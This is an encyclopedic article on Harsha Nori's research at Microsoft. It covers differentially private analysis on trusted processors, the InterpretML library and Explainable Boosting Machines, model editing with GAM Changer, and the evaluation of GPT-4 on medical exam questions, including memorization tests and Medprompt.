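# Harsha Nori: career and research at Microsoft

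## Roles, teams and collaborators at Microsoft

Harsha Nori is a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft and head of AI at Microsoft AI Health, the health unit of the Microsoft AI division. Nori co-founded InterpretML, an open-source library for building models people can understand. Later work includes MAI-DxO, a system that works through a diagnosis step by step, and tests of the language model GPT-4 on medical questions.

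Most of Nori's research before 2023 concerns the difference between glass-box and black-box models. In a glass-box model, a person can see exactly how each input affects the prediction. Linear regression, an old example, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A black-box model's calculation is too complex to read directly, so people have to explain it or test it from outside. In the conference talk *Unified tooling for machine learning interpretability*, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana described the usual trade-off, which is that the most accurate models, such as neural networks, tend to be harder to understand than less accurate ones.

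Language models such as GPT-4 learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests. GPT-4 is a black box. Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. According to King and Nori (2025) in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination were among the earliest benchmarks for AI in medicine.

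### Posts and dates

Nori graduated from the Georgia Institute of Technology. Before joining Aether, Microsoft's internal group on AI, engineering and ethics, Nori worked as an applied scientist on malware detection, large-scale experimentation and time-series forecasting (predicting a quantity's future values from its past ones). These facts come from a short biography, without dates, that Nori wrote for Microsoft's staff pages.

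Nori was already publishing from Microsoft in the late 2010s. The speaker biographies for the interpretability talk, which introduced a new Microsoft toolkit, describe Nori as a data scientist, as does Microsoft Research's May 2020 article *Fairness and interpretability in AI*. The title Director of Research Engineering for Aether probably came later. Nori's staff biography mentions recent work on Guidance, a library that helps developers write prompts and control what language models produce. The same page features a GPT-4 study from March 2023, so Nori was probably still at Aether that year.

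Nori had moved to Microsoft AI by mid-2025. On June 30, Nori and Dominic King announced MAI-DxO on the division's website. Three days later, Mikhail (2025) called Nori head of AI at Microsoft AI Health in a Fortune article, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*. Lapid (2026) gave Nori the same job title in a Reuters report of October 22, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*.

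Microsoft's own pages conflict with this. At the end of July 2026, the staff page still listed Nori at Aether, and in August the project page for Microsoft's *Intelligible, Interpretable, and Transparent Machine Learning* still listed Nori as Director, Research Engineering. It is more likely that the older pages are out of date than that Nori holds both posts, because the staff biography does not mention MAI-DxO, which had been public for a year by then.

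### Aether and Microsoft AI

In 2020, Aether stood for "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research". It had working groups on particular problems, and their leaders helped shape Microsoft's approach to responsible AI. Hanna Wallach co-chaired the working group on fairness, and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan co-chaired the one on interpretability. Both were researchers at Microsoft Research who later wrote papers with Nori.

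One example of Aether's work is a fairness checklist that Wallach produced with Wortman Vaughan, Luke Stark and Michael Madaio. Microsoft Research reported that people in industry kept asking Wallach for a software tool that would find unfairness in a system at the press of a button. Wallach thought that no single tool could do this, and that people needed a structure for thinking the problem through. The checklist covers six stages of a system's life, from first idea to later changes, and 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies helped design it. The researchers left out numerical thresholds because they wanted teams to discuss their systems, not just tick boxes. They did see a place for software alongside the checklist, such as Fairlearn, a Python package for measuring and reducing unfair differences between groups.

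The job of Nori's team at Aether, in Nori's description, was to get responsible-AI research to practitioners through open-source tools, libraries and "integrations into ML platforms". As well as publishing methods and evidence, a research engineer has to produce code that other people can install and run on their own data. For example, the InterpretML toolkit that Nori and colleagues presented contained the first Python implementation of GA2M, a learning algorithm that Microsoft had already developed. Most data scientists use Python, so the new code made the algorithm available to many more people.

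Microsoft AI builds models and consumer products. Mustafa Suleyman was its chief executive in mid-2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*. By October 2026, the division's website listed its own models for code, speech, transcription, reasoning and images. It published *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) on the same site.

The division started a dedicated consumer health effort at the end of 2024, led by clinicians, designers, engineers and AI scientists. King and Nori said it was interested in health because people were already having more than 50 million health-related sessions a day on Microsoft's consumer AI products, including Bing and Copilot. At Aether, Nori's users were mainly data scientists and engineers. The health work is ultimately for patients and doctors, although MAI-DxO was still a research demonstration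 when King and Nori announced it.

### Private data on trusted processors

Nori's first papers listed in the computer science bibliography dblp (*Harsha Nori*) are about privacy. The earliest, a 2018 paper by Bolin Ding, Nori, Paul Li and Joshua Allen, is about comparing the averages of populations without collecting anyone's true data. This is close to the experimentation work in Nori's biography, since a product experiment usually compares two groups of users.

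A more ambitious paper, *An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors* (Allen, Nori and colleagues, 2018), followed at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference. It is about how a company could compute accurate statistics about users who do not trust it with their data. The other four authors were Ding, Olga Ohrimenko, Janardhan Kulkarni and Sergey Yekhanin.

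The paper builds on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person in the data. Take two databases, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's record, and a program A that uses some randomness. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely, so someone who reads the result learns nearly the same thing whatever that record contained. Programs usually achieve this by adding random noise.

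In the global model of differential privacy, users send their raw data to a collector, who computes the answer and adds noise once. In the local model, each user adds noise to their own data before sending it. Apple, Google and Microsoft had all chosen the local model for their products because it does not require users to trust the company. But the noise from all those users adds up. For a count of visits to each website by n users, the error is at least on the order of √n in the local model and around 1/ε in the global model. With a million users and ε equal to 1, the errors are roughly 1,000 and 1, ignoring constant factors.

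Allen and colleagues wanted the accuracy of the global model without the trusted collector, so they had a processor do the collector's job. Their main example, Intel's SGX, lets a program run in an "enclave", a private region of memory. The data is readable only inside the chip, which encrypts everything it writes out to memory. Before uploading anything, users can check a message signed by the processor that identifies the exact program in the enclave. The program can also include a fixed privacy budget, so that it shuts down once the company's queries have leaked the agreed amount of information.

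Encryption does not hide which memory addresses the program uses. Suppose the program counts users by age range, reading each record and then updating the counter for that person's range. Someone who controls the machine cannot read the records or the counters, but can see which counter changes after each record. From this they can work out which users are in the same age range and reconstruct the exact histogram. Adding noise to the final answer does not prevent this.

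The authors therefore proposed a stricter definition, oblivious differential privacy. It applies the inequality above to the result and the pattern of memory accesses together. A program could satisfy it by touching every counter for every record, but with many counters this is very slow. (If all the counters fit in the enclave's small private memory there is no problem, but counts of word pairs, which text prediction uses, do not fit.) For a histogram with k categories, their faster method works like this:

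1. For each category, draw a random amount of noise from a Laplace distribution, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak, with scale 2/ε.
2. Append fake records to each category. Their number is a fixed amount, 10 log n/ε, plus that category's noise. The fixed amount is there because noise can be negative and nobody can append a negative number of records.
3. Append dummy records that belong to no category, until the length of the database depends only on n, k and ε.
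4. Shuffle everything, using a method that hides the new order from anyone watching the memory.
5. Go through the shuffled records and add one to the matching counter each time. For a dummy, visit the next counter in rotation and write its value back unchanged. At the end, subtract the fixed amount from every counter.

The noise is already in the data before the counting starts, so a watcher who tallies the memory accesses can recover only a noisy histogram, which the company was going to receive anyway. If any noise value is too large for step 2, the program sets all the noise to zero. This happens with probability at most 1/n², which is why the guarantee has a small δ.

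Allen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − θ, every count is within (2/ε) · log(k/θ) of the truth. For 1,000 categories and ε equal to 1, all counts are within about 20 of their true values 95% of the time, however many users there are. This error bound matches that of the standard global method, and the running time grows only a little faster than the amount of data. They also gave methods for finding the most common items and for counting distinct ones, such as the number of different websites that users visit. For counting distinct items, they knew of no reasonable local method that avoided error proportional to the number of users.

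These are theorems, not measurements of a working system. The authors counted memory accesses but left out the overhead of encryption and of setting up the enclave. They did not address attacks that time the program's steps, though they thought the definition could be extended to cover them. They criticised a rival approach, in which an intermediary makes users' data anonymous, because it "only shifts the trust boundary". One could say something similar about enclaves, since users have to trust that the chip works as its manufacturer promises.

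Nori and Kulkarni worked together again in 2021 on a differentially private glass-box model, and in 2023 they wrote a paper with Yekhanin about generating private synthetic images.

### Main collaborators

Rich Caruana is Nori's most frequent co-author, with more than a dozen joint papers between 2019 and 2024 listed on dblp. Caruana is a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research who previously held faculty positions at Cornell, Carnegie Mellon and UCLA's medical school. On the page for Caruana's talk *The Science Behind InterpretML*, Microsoft credits Caruana with creating the Explainable Boosting Machine, the glass-box model that InterpretML made widely available. Caruana's interest in such models grew out of a practical problem. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Caruana recalled training a neural network that was the most accurate model anyone could get from a certain data set,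 then having to ask whether it was safe to use.

The 2019 InterpretML paper's other two authors were Samuel Jenkins and Paul Koch. Jenkins, like Nori, was a data scientist at the time, and Koch is a principal research software engineer.

Scott Lundberg and Marco Tulio Ribeiro, both then at Microsoft Research, came to interpretability through work on black-box models, which nobody can read directly. Lundberg created SHAP and Ribeiro created LIME, two methods for explaining such models' predictions, according to Microsoft's video series *The Science Behind InterpretML*. In 2020 they joined Caruana, Nori and Jenkins on a conference contribution about best practices in explainable machine learning, so the group included people working on black-box models and people working on models that can be read directly.

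Nori worked with Eric Horvitz on language models. They wrote a widely discussed 2023 report on early experiments with GPT-4 with Lundberg, Ribeiro and ten others, and Horvitz was the last-named author on both of Nori's GPT-4 medical papers that year. Horvitz and Nori also wrote posts for Microsoft about how to get better answers from such models without retraining them.

Dominic King, a doctor, leads the health unit where Nori now works. In 2025 Mikhail gave King's title as vice president of health at Microsoft AI, and by October 2026 Lapid gave it as corporate vice president. Nori is head of AI on King's team, which is developing the diagnostic system.

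## Interpretable models and InterpretML, 2019 to 2022

The neural network whose safety Caruana had to judge came out of a pneumonia project in the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict each patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), the network had an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple glass-box model. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.)

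Another system on the project was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. In the abstract of an AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalled that this system learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

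So the rule was accurate for patients who had received that treatment, but the hospital would have used the model to decide who needed it. It would have sent people with asthma home without the care that made their risk low. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care.

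The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team could fix that, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but could not see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have rated them as low-risk too, and nobody would have known to check. The team therefore used logistic regression, which had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but through a single negative weight that anyone could find and change.

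In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to data from 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible glass-box model, an ancestor of the one in InterpretML. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than that of random forests (0.846), a common black-box method, and logistic regression (0.843). It learned the asthma pattern again, and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The original project had not noticed these last two patterns, which Caruana and colleagues suspected had the same cause. Whether such a pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) described the unrepaired model as a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under normal care.

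### InterpretML and the Explainable Boosting Machine

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a package that includes glass-box models, such as linear models and rule lists, and methods such as LIME and SHAP for explaining black-box models. All of them use the same style of commands as scikit-learn, a popular Python library, and a shared dashboard displays the results. A data scientist can train a glass-box model and a black-box model on the same data, then compare their accuracy and explanations without learning a new tool for each.

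The package also introduced the Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, which has this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability p of "yes". The function g converts that probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which contributions can be added. The constant β₀ is the intercept. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how much one input, such as age, contributes at each of its values. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs and appears as a heat map. In linear regression every fⱼ would be a straight line, but an EBM can learn, for example, that risk is flat until age 50 and then climbs.

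The curves come from boosting, which builds a model out of many small corrections:

1. Sort each input's values into bins with roughly equal numbers of records, and start every curve at zero.
2. Take one input, such as age, and grow a small decision tree that uses only age to predict the model's current errors. With the usual limit of three leaves, the tree divides ages into at most three ranges and gives each range a number.
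3. Multiply those numbers by a low learning rate, such as 0.01, and add them to the age curve.
4. Recalculate the errors and do the same for the next input. After the last input, go back to age, and continue for up to several thousand rounds.
5. Look for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining errors. Keep the most useful pairs and train them in rotation too.

Each tree in steps 2 to 4 uses only one input, so all the age trees add up to a single age curve. Cycling through the inputs matters when they are correlated. In ordinary boosting, each new tree can use whichever input helps most. If the first tree uses one of two nearly identical inputs, it removes much of the signal that the other could have explained, and the chosen input can get most of the credit. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) identifies this as an important reason why explanations of boosted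 trees change from one training run to the next. An EBM cycles through the inputs and makes each correction tiny, so their order hardly matters.

Most of this method existed before InterpretML. Yin Lou, Caruana and Johannes Gehrke published work in 2012 on using boosting to fit a separate curve for each input. In 2013, with Giles Hooker, they added terms for pairs of inputs and produced GA2M, the algorithm that Nori and colleagues implemented in InterpretML as the EBM.

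The software also shifts each curve so that its average contribution across the training data is zero. This makes it easy to remove an input's effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pneumonia model has an intercept of −2.0, and that a patient's age contributes +0.8 and asthma −0.5. The total is −1.7, and the predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e^1.7), or about 15%. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the total becomes −1.2 and the risk rises to about 23%. The rest of the model stays the same and doesn't need retraining.

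### How accurate EBMs are

Nori and colleagues compared EBMs with four other methods, including two popular versions of boosted trees, XGBoost and LightGBM. The scores are AUROCs:

| Data set | Rows | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM | Random forest | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
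| Telecom customers leaving | 7,043 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Adult income | 32,561 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit card fraud | 284,807 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.685 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

The results suggest that people often lose little accuracy by choosing a model they can read. They are thin evidence that EBMs are better than the alternatives, though. There are only five data sets, and the EBM's largest lead over XGBoost is on the one with 303 rows, where a few patients can move the score a lot. All the models also used their default settings. LightGBM's 0.685 on credit card fraud is probably a sign of how much this matters, since XGBoost is a similar method and scored 0.981. (The defaults may have held back the EBM too, as the authors had chosen them for speed.)

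Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, trained EBMs with default settings and got 0.929 on adult income and 0.983 on credit card fraud, close to the 2019 scores. On heart disease they got 0.887, lower than logistic regression's 0.895 in the original table.

### Adding privacy

An EBM trained on medical records could reveal information about the patients. Nori, Caruana, Zhiqi Bu, Judy Hanwen Shen and Janardhan Kulkarni addressed this risk in *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) by building differential privacy into the training.

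Every time a training method uses the data, it has to add noise, which reduces accuracy. EBMs suit this well because relatively few steps in their training need the data. They already take the inputs in rotation, so they don't need the data to choose the next one. The authors also chose each tree's split points at random, which they found reduced accuracy only slightly. They added noise only to the count of records in each bin, before training began, and to the sum of the errors in each leaf of each tree. Each leaf holds about a third of the data on average, so the noise has a small effect on any one number.

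The noise also has to protect privacy across the whole training run. In the accounting method they used, the total privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of steps. Training for 300 rounds on 46 inputs takes 13,800 steps, so the total loss is about 117 times the loss from one step.

The authors reported that AUROC fell by at most 0.05 on four classification tasks, even with strong privacy (ε = 0.5). Their detailed results show a slightly larger drop, from 0.847 to 0.793, on one of them, which used hospital data with the same number of patients and inputs as the pneumonia set. At a looser ε of 4, the score on that task was 0.835. There was no measurable loss on credit card fraud. At ε = 4, the average AUROC was 0.88 for private EBMs, compared with 0.62 for private boosted trees and 0.56 for private logistic regression.

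Predicting quantities was harder. For Californian house prices, the EBM's typical error rose from about $52,000 without privacy to $73,000 at ε = 8 and $80,000 at ε = 0.5.

Being able to read the model helps limit the damage from noise. At ε = 1, the noise distorted the hospital model's age curve so that 80-year-olds seemed at considerably lower risk than people of 77 or 82. A doctor can see that this is almost certainly false and flatten the dip. The correction uses no patient data, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. In a black-box model, the same noise could do similar harm without anyone noticing. But to make this kind of correction, someone has to know what the curve should look like, which is easier for age than for an obscure blood test.

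### Whether people understand the charts

All of this assumes that users will notice when a curve looks wrong. Nori, Jenkins and Caruana helped test that assumption in *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study led by Harmanpreet Kaur, with Wallach and Wortman Vaughan. The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about problems they commonly met at work. They then built six such problems into an exercise with US census data on income and watched 11 data scientists work through it. Six used InterpretML's glass-box model, and five used SHAP to explain a black-box model.

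In one case, the researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. This imitates a common way of filling in missing values, and it produced a sharp spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

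The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists, assigning each at random to one of the two tools. About half saw charts with the input names shuffled so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Very few participants could say what the score on the charts meant. For the curves of individual inputs, 1.9% described it accurately and almost half did not understand it at all. Some participants trusted the tools simply because they were public and popular.

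Compared with SHAP's users, InterpretML's users read the charts more accurately and with less mental effort, and were more sceptical of the models behind the shuffled charts. But people in the survey saw fixed charts of an unfamiliar data set, and they might be more careful with their own models at work. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) received an honourable mention at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

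### Editing a model with GAM Changer

People who spot a problem in a model need a way to fix it. GAM Changer, a browser-based tool, lets them do this without writing code. Wang, Kale and colleagues presented the first version in *GAM Changer* (2021) and followed it with a fuller paper, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022). Nori, Caruana and two physicians from NYU Langone Health co-wrote both papers.

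A user can select part of a curve and drag, flatten or smooth it, make it only rise or fall, or delete its effect. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, either for everyone or only for the people affected, and shows what those people have in common. It records every edit so that others can review or undo it, and the user must confirm each one before saving.

The team used it on the pneumonia model. According to the age curve, patients over 100 had about the same risk as people 30 years younger, perhaps because the data contained so few of them. The physicians worried that very old patients would not get care, so the team raised their risk to match that of slightly younger patients. Accuracy fell by 0.0004, and the tool showed that the change mostly affected women, who tend to live longer. The team also set the asthma effect to zero. They called this a conservative edit,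 because people with asthma may well have a higher risk than average. For the same reason, the 23% in the invented example above could still be too low.

Accuracy on old data is a poor guide to whether such edits are right. The asthmatic patients in the pneumonia data did die less often, so a safer model can score slightly worse on that data. Wang and colleagues said the real test of an edited model is how it performs in use. They planned to test an edited model for pediatric sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a large hospital.

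They also tried the tool with seven data scientists, who all gave it 7 out of 7 for enjoyment. All seven already built this type of model, and the team had recruited them through InterpretML's discussion board, so they were a friendly audience. The participants disagreed about what to edit. In a loan model, people with almost no debt got lower scores than people with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing, but two of the five removed the pattern anyway. One of them worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Wang and colleagues accepted that their safeguards could not prevent deliberate manipulation, and called for guidelines and more work on auditing edits.

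### Later uses and criticism

Researchers now also use EBMs outside medicine. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that finds signs of strong storms in satellite images, with maps of how much each input contributed at every pixel. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) reports that SHAP, applied to an EBM without pairwise interactions, recovered the model's own curves. This is a useful check on the explanations, since SHAP should recover the curves of a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input.

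Liyanage and Thayasivam extended the training method by searching for settings that kept predictions accurate while reducing the gap between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income. Sex fell from the fourth most important input to the tenth, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.93. The model may still treat men and women differently, because other inputs can carry some of the same information as sex.

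In *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) describe a problem much like the asthma one. They trained an EBM on data from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to predict where the ground would slide sideways. The model learned that very shallow groundwater makes sliding less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had groundwater that shallow, and just two of them had slid, probably because of something missing from the data, such as soil type. The researchers replaced the implausible parts of the curves, which reduced accuracy by 4–5%. Even before this change, the EBM was less accurate than XGBoost, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.92.

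A curve can also mislead when nothing about it looks odd. Suppose a data set records education twice, as a qualification and as years of schooling. A model could attribute the whole effect of education to one, or half to each, and make nearly the same predictions. Someone who saw only one of the curves might conclude that education hardly matters. This was one of the six problems in Kaur's exercise, and three of the 11 participants noticed it. Caruana and colleagues had warned in 2015 that adding or removing correlated inputs would change the other curves, and that people should not interpret them as causal.

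Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, showed this using artificial data with known relationships. They trained one model on the three inputs that directly affected the outcome, then swapped one of these for a correlated input that had no direct effect. The average error barely changed, from 0.528 to 0.539, even though the second model attributed an effect to the substitute input. Their models used small neural networks for the curves, so the experiment does not show how often this happens with EBMs, but the underlying problem applies to any model that adds up separate curves. Training in rotation makes an EBM spread the effect more evenly across correlated inputs, but it cannot identify which of them affects the outcome.

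Explanations of black-box models have the same problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 XGBoost models trained on the same breast cancer data with different random seeds. For two almost perfectly correlated measurements of tumour size, SHAP's ranking of which mattered more flipped 48% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several models that are about equally accurate, so that they can see which curves stay the same across models.

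## Testing GPT-4 on medical questions, 2023 to 2024

Anyone who wants to know what GPT-4 can do in medicine has to test it from outside, because it has no curves for a doctor to read or edit. When OpenAI made the model public in March 2023, Nori, King and colleagues reported its results on medical exams in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). (This is Nicholas King of Microsoft, not Dominic King.) One of the five authors, Scott Mayer McKinney, worked at OpenAI. Nori and Horvitz also co-wrote a broader report on GPT-4, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which came out the same month.

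Nori and his co-authors tested GPT-4 mainly on official practice questions for the USMLE, the three-step US licensing exam that doctors must pass to practise without supervision. They bought one set, the Self Assessments, from the National Board of Medical Examiners. It has 2,173 questions, and the other set, the Sample Exam, has 376. They also used public benchmarks such as MedQA, which has 1,273 questions in the style of the US exam.

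They kept the prompts plain on purpose. Each one had a line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, then the question, its options and an opening bracket for the model to complete with a letter. The model had no room to reason in writing. In one version the prompt also included five solved questions, picked at random. These are the percentages of correct answers with solved examples in the prompt:

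| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Flan-PaLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USMLE Self Assessments | 86.7 | 53.6 | – |
| USMLE Sample Exam | 86.7 | 58.8 | – |
| MedQA (four options) | 81.4 | 53.6 | 60.3 |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.4 | 51.0 | 56.5 |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 74.4 | 60.2 | 79.0 |

Candidates need roughly 60% to pass the USMLE. GPT-4 scored more than 20 points above that, and GPT-3.5 fell just short. Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's general model Flan-PaLM, had reached 67.2% on MedQA with more elaborate prompts. Google had not released either model, so Nori and colleagues could not run them on the official exams and relied on published scores.

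Nori and his co-authors also tested GPT-4 as it was before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. That version typically scored 3 to 5 points higher, so that training seems to have reduced the model's accuracy.

### Calibration

A doctor can use a model's confidence only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. To check this, Nori and colleagues took the probability that the model assigned to its chosen letter, grouped answers with similar probabilities, and counted how many in each group were right. Where GPT-4's average probability was 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time, which is close to its overall score, so users could learn almost nothing from its high confidence.

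This method needs a fixed list of options. When a model writes a diagnosis in its own words, it can phrase the same answer in many ways, so there is no single probability to read off. The authors described calibration for longer answers as an open research problem.

### Memorization

GPT-4 might have scored well because the exam questions were in its training data. OpenAI had not published that data, so Nori and his coauthors devised a test called MELD. It gives the model the first half of a question, has it generate text as long as the second half, and measures how closely that text matches the actual second half. GPT-4 reproduced questions from SQuAD 2.0, a public reading-comprehension benchmark, with 99% overlap in 17% of cases. The overlap never reached 50% on the two USMLE sets.

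A close match is good evidence that a text was in the training data, but the authors acknowledged that the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't. A model might have learned the answer to a question without being able to reproduce its wording. They also argued that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the official questions because these were behind a paywall. This argument is stronger for the Self Assessments than for the Sample Exam, which the exam's website offers as free PDFs. GPT-4 scored the same on both, which is some evidence that the free PDFs did not inflate its Sample Exam score, though the two sets may not be equally hard.

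A year later, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, found a way to measure how much memorization inflates a score. Caruana was one of the other authors. They worked with tables of data, the kind of material Nori had used for EBMs, and began with four tests of whether a model could reproduce a table:

- Continue the file from its first rows.
- Complete the next row from a random place in the file.
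- Fill in one missing value that is nearly unique, such as a name.
- Give the first piece of the next row.

GPT-4 had memorized essentially all of four popular data sets, including the *Titanic* passenger list. For the adult income data, which Nori and colleagues had used in 2019 to compare EBMs with other models, there was evidence only that it had memorized the opening rows.

The researchers then gave GPT-4 twenty solved examples from a table and asked it to predict the outcome for other rows. On the *Titanic* data, it predicted who survived with 96% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. When the researchers altered a few digits and disguised the names, which barely changes the problem, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 82%. Across the memorized data sets, such changes lowered its accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points, but they made no significant difference on data sets that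 had not been freely available online before 2022.

The result was even clearer for share prices. The researchers showed GPT-4 twenty days of the NASDAQ index and asked for the next day's value. The model's typical error was 0.07% for 2020, which its training data covered, and 1.30% for 2022, after that data ended. Repeating the previous day's value gave an error of 1.20% for 2022.

Bordt and colleagues could not control what went into the training data, and their old and new data sets differed in other ways too. Even so, altering the test items shows whether memorization changes the score, which MELD cannot show. The same approach could work for exam questions.

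### Medprompt

In March 2023, asking GPT-4 to "think step by step" had not improved its exam scores, and neither had examples chosen by clinicians. By November a larger team had found a combination that worked. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, called it Medprompt. It leaves the model itself unchanged and works as follows:

1. **Similar examples.** A small model converts every question in a training set into a vector, a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For each new question, Medprompt finds the five closest and puts them in the prompt.
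2. **Model-written reasoning.** Each example comes with an explanation that GPT-4 wrote in advance. If GPT-4 reached the wrong answer, Medprompt drops that example, since its reasoning is probably faulty.
3. **Voting over shuffled options.** GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. Shuffling helps because GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions in the list.

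On MedQA, written reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, while examples and voting each added 2.2 points. These figures are approximate because they depend on the order in which the researchers introduced the techniques. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with explanations it wrote itself and 83.8% with ones written by clinicians. The researchers suggested that GPT-4's explanations might suit the model better because they were longer and more detailed.

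With all three steps, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA. Med-PaLM 2, Google's newer medical model, had scored 86.5%, so Medprompt made 27% fewer errors. Medprompt needed five calls to the model per question, while Med-PaLM 2 used as many as 44. With twenty examples and eleven votes, the score rose to 90.6%.

Nori and colleagues reported the best results to date on all nine benchmarks they tried, but some of the margins were tiny. On PubMedQA, Medprompt scored 82.0% to Med-PaLM 2's 81.8%, a difference of one question in 500. The two tied on the professional medicine benchmark.

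People who try many prompts on the same questions can end up with one that suits only those questions. To check for this, Nori and his colleagues set aside a random 20% of each benchmark until final testing. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so there was no sign of the problem. Nothing in the method is specific to medicine, and it improved scores in subjects such as law, accounting and philosophy by about as much as in medicine.

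### General models against medical ones

The MedQA result shows that one general model beat one medical model. It does not show that medical training is useless, because GPT-4 and the model underneath Med-PaLM 2 differed in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare GPT-4 with a medically trained version of GPT-4. The authors themselves thought that such training might add to the benefits of prompting. (*OpenMedLM* later made a similar case for prompting with open-source models, according to *OpenMedLM*'s full title.)

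In June 2026, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues published a larger comparison in *Nature Medicine*. They tested three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, against two tools built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On realistic health conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two medical tools scored just over 60%.

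Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably trained on the benchmark answers, and AI models had also done the grading. Spichak (2026) recounts in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that Oermann's team responded by adding 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three doctors ranked each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models won again. Two outside researchers found this the most convincing part of the study, though one, Marzyeh Ghassemi, thought a holistic ranking favoured the more fluent, conversational models.

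OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann defended the results and said the team had followed the disclosure rules. In a later preprint, OpenEvidence did better than general models, but Spichak notes that the company helped develop and run the data collection and paid the doctors who judged the answers.

The evidence since 2023 on written questions mostly supports Nori and colleagues, but it has the same weakness as their comparison. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It warned that this could not show medical training to be ineffective, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability. The case for specialised models is stronger when cost matters or the task involves images. According to *An open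 vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the medical model MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical image tasks. Its smallest version cost about 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison.

### Medprompt and reasoning models
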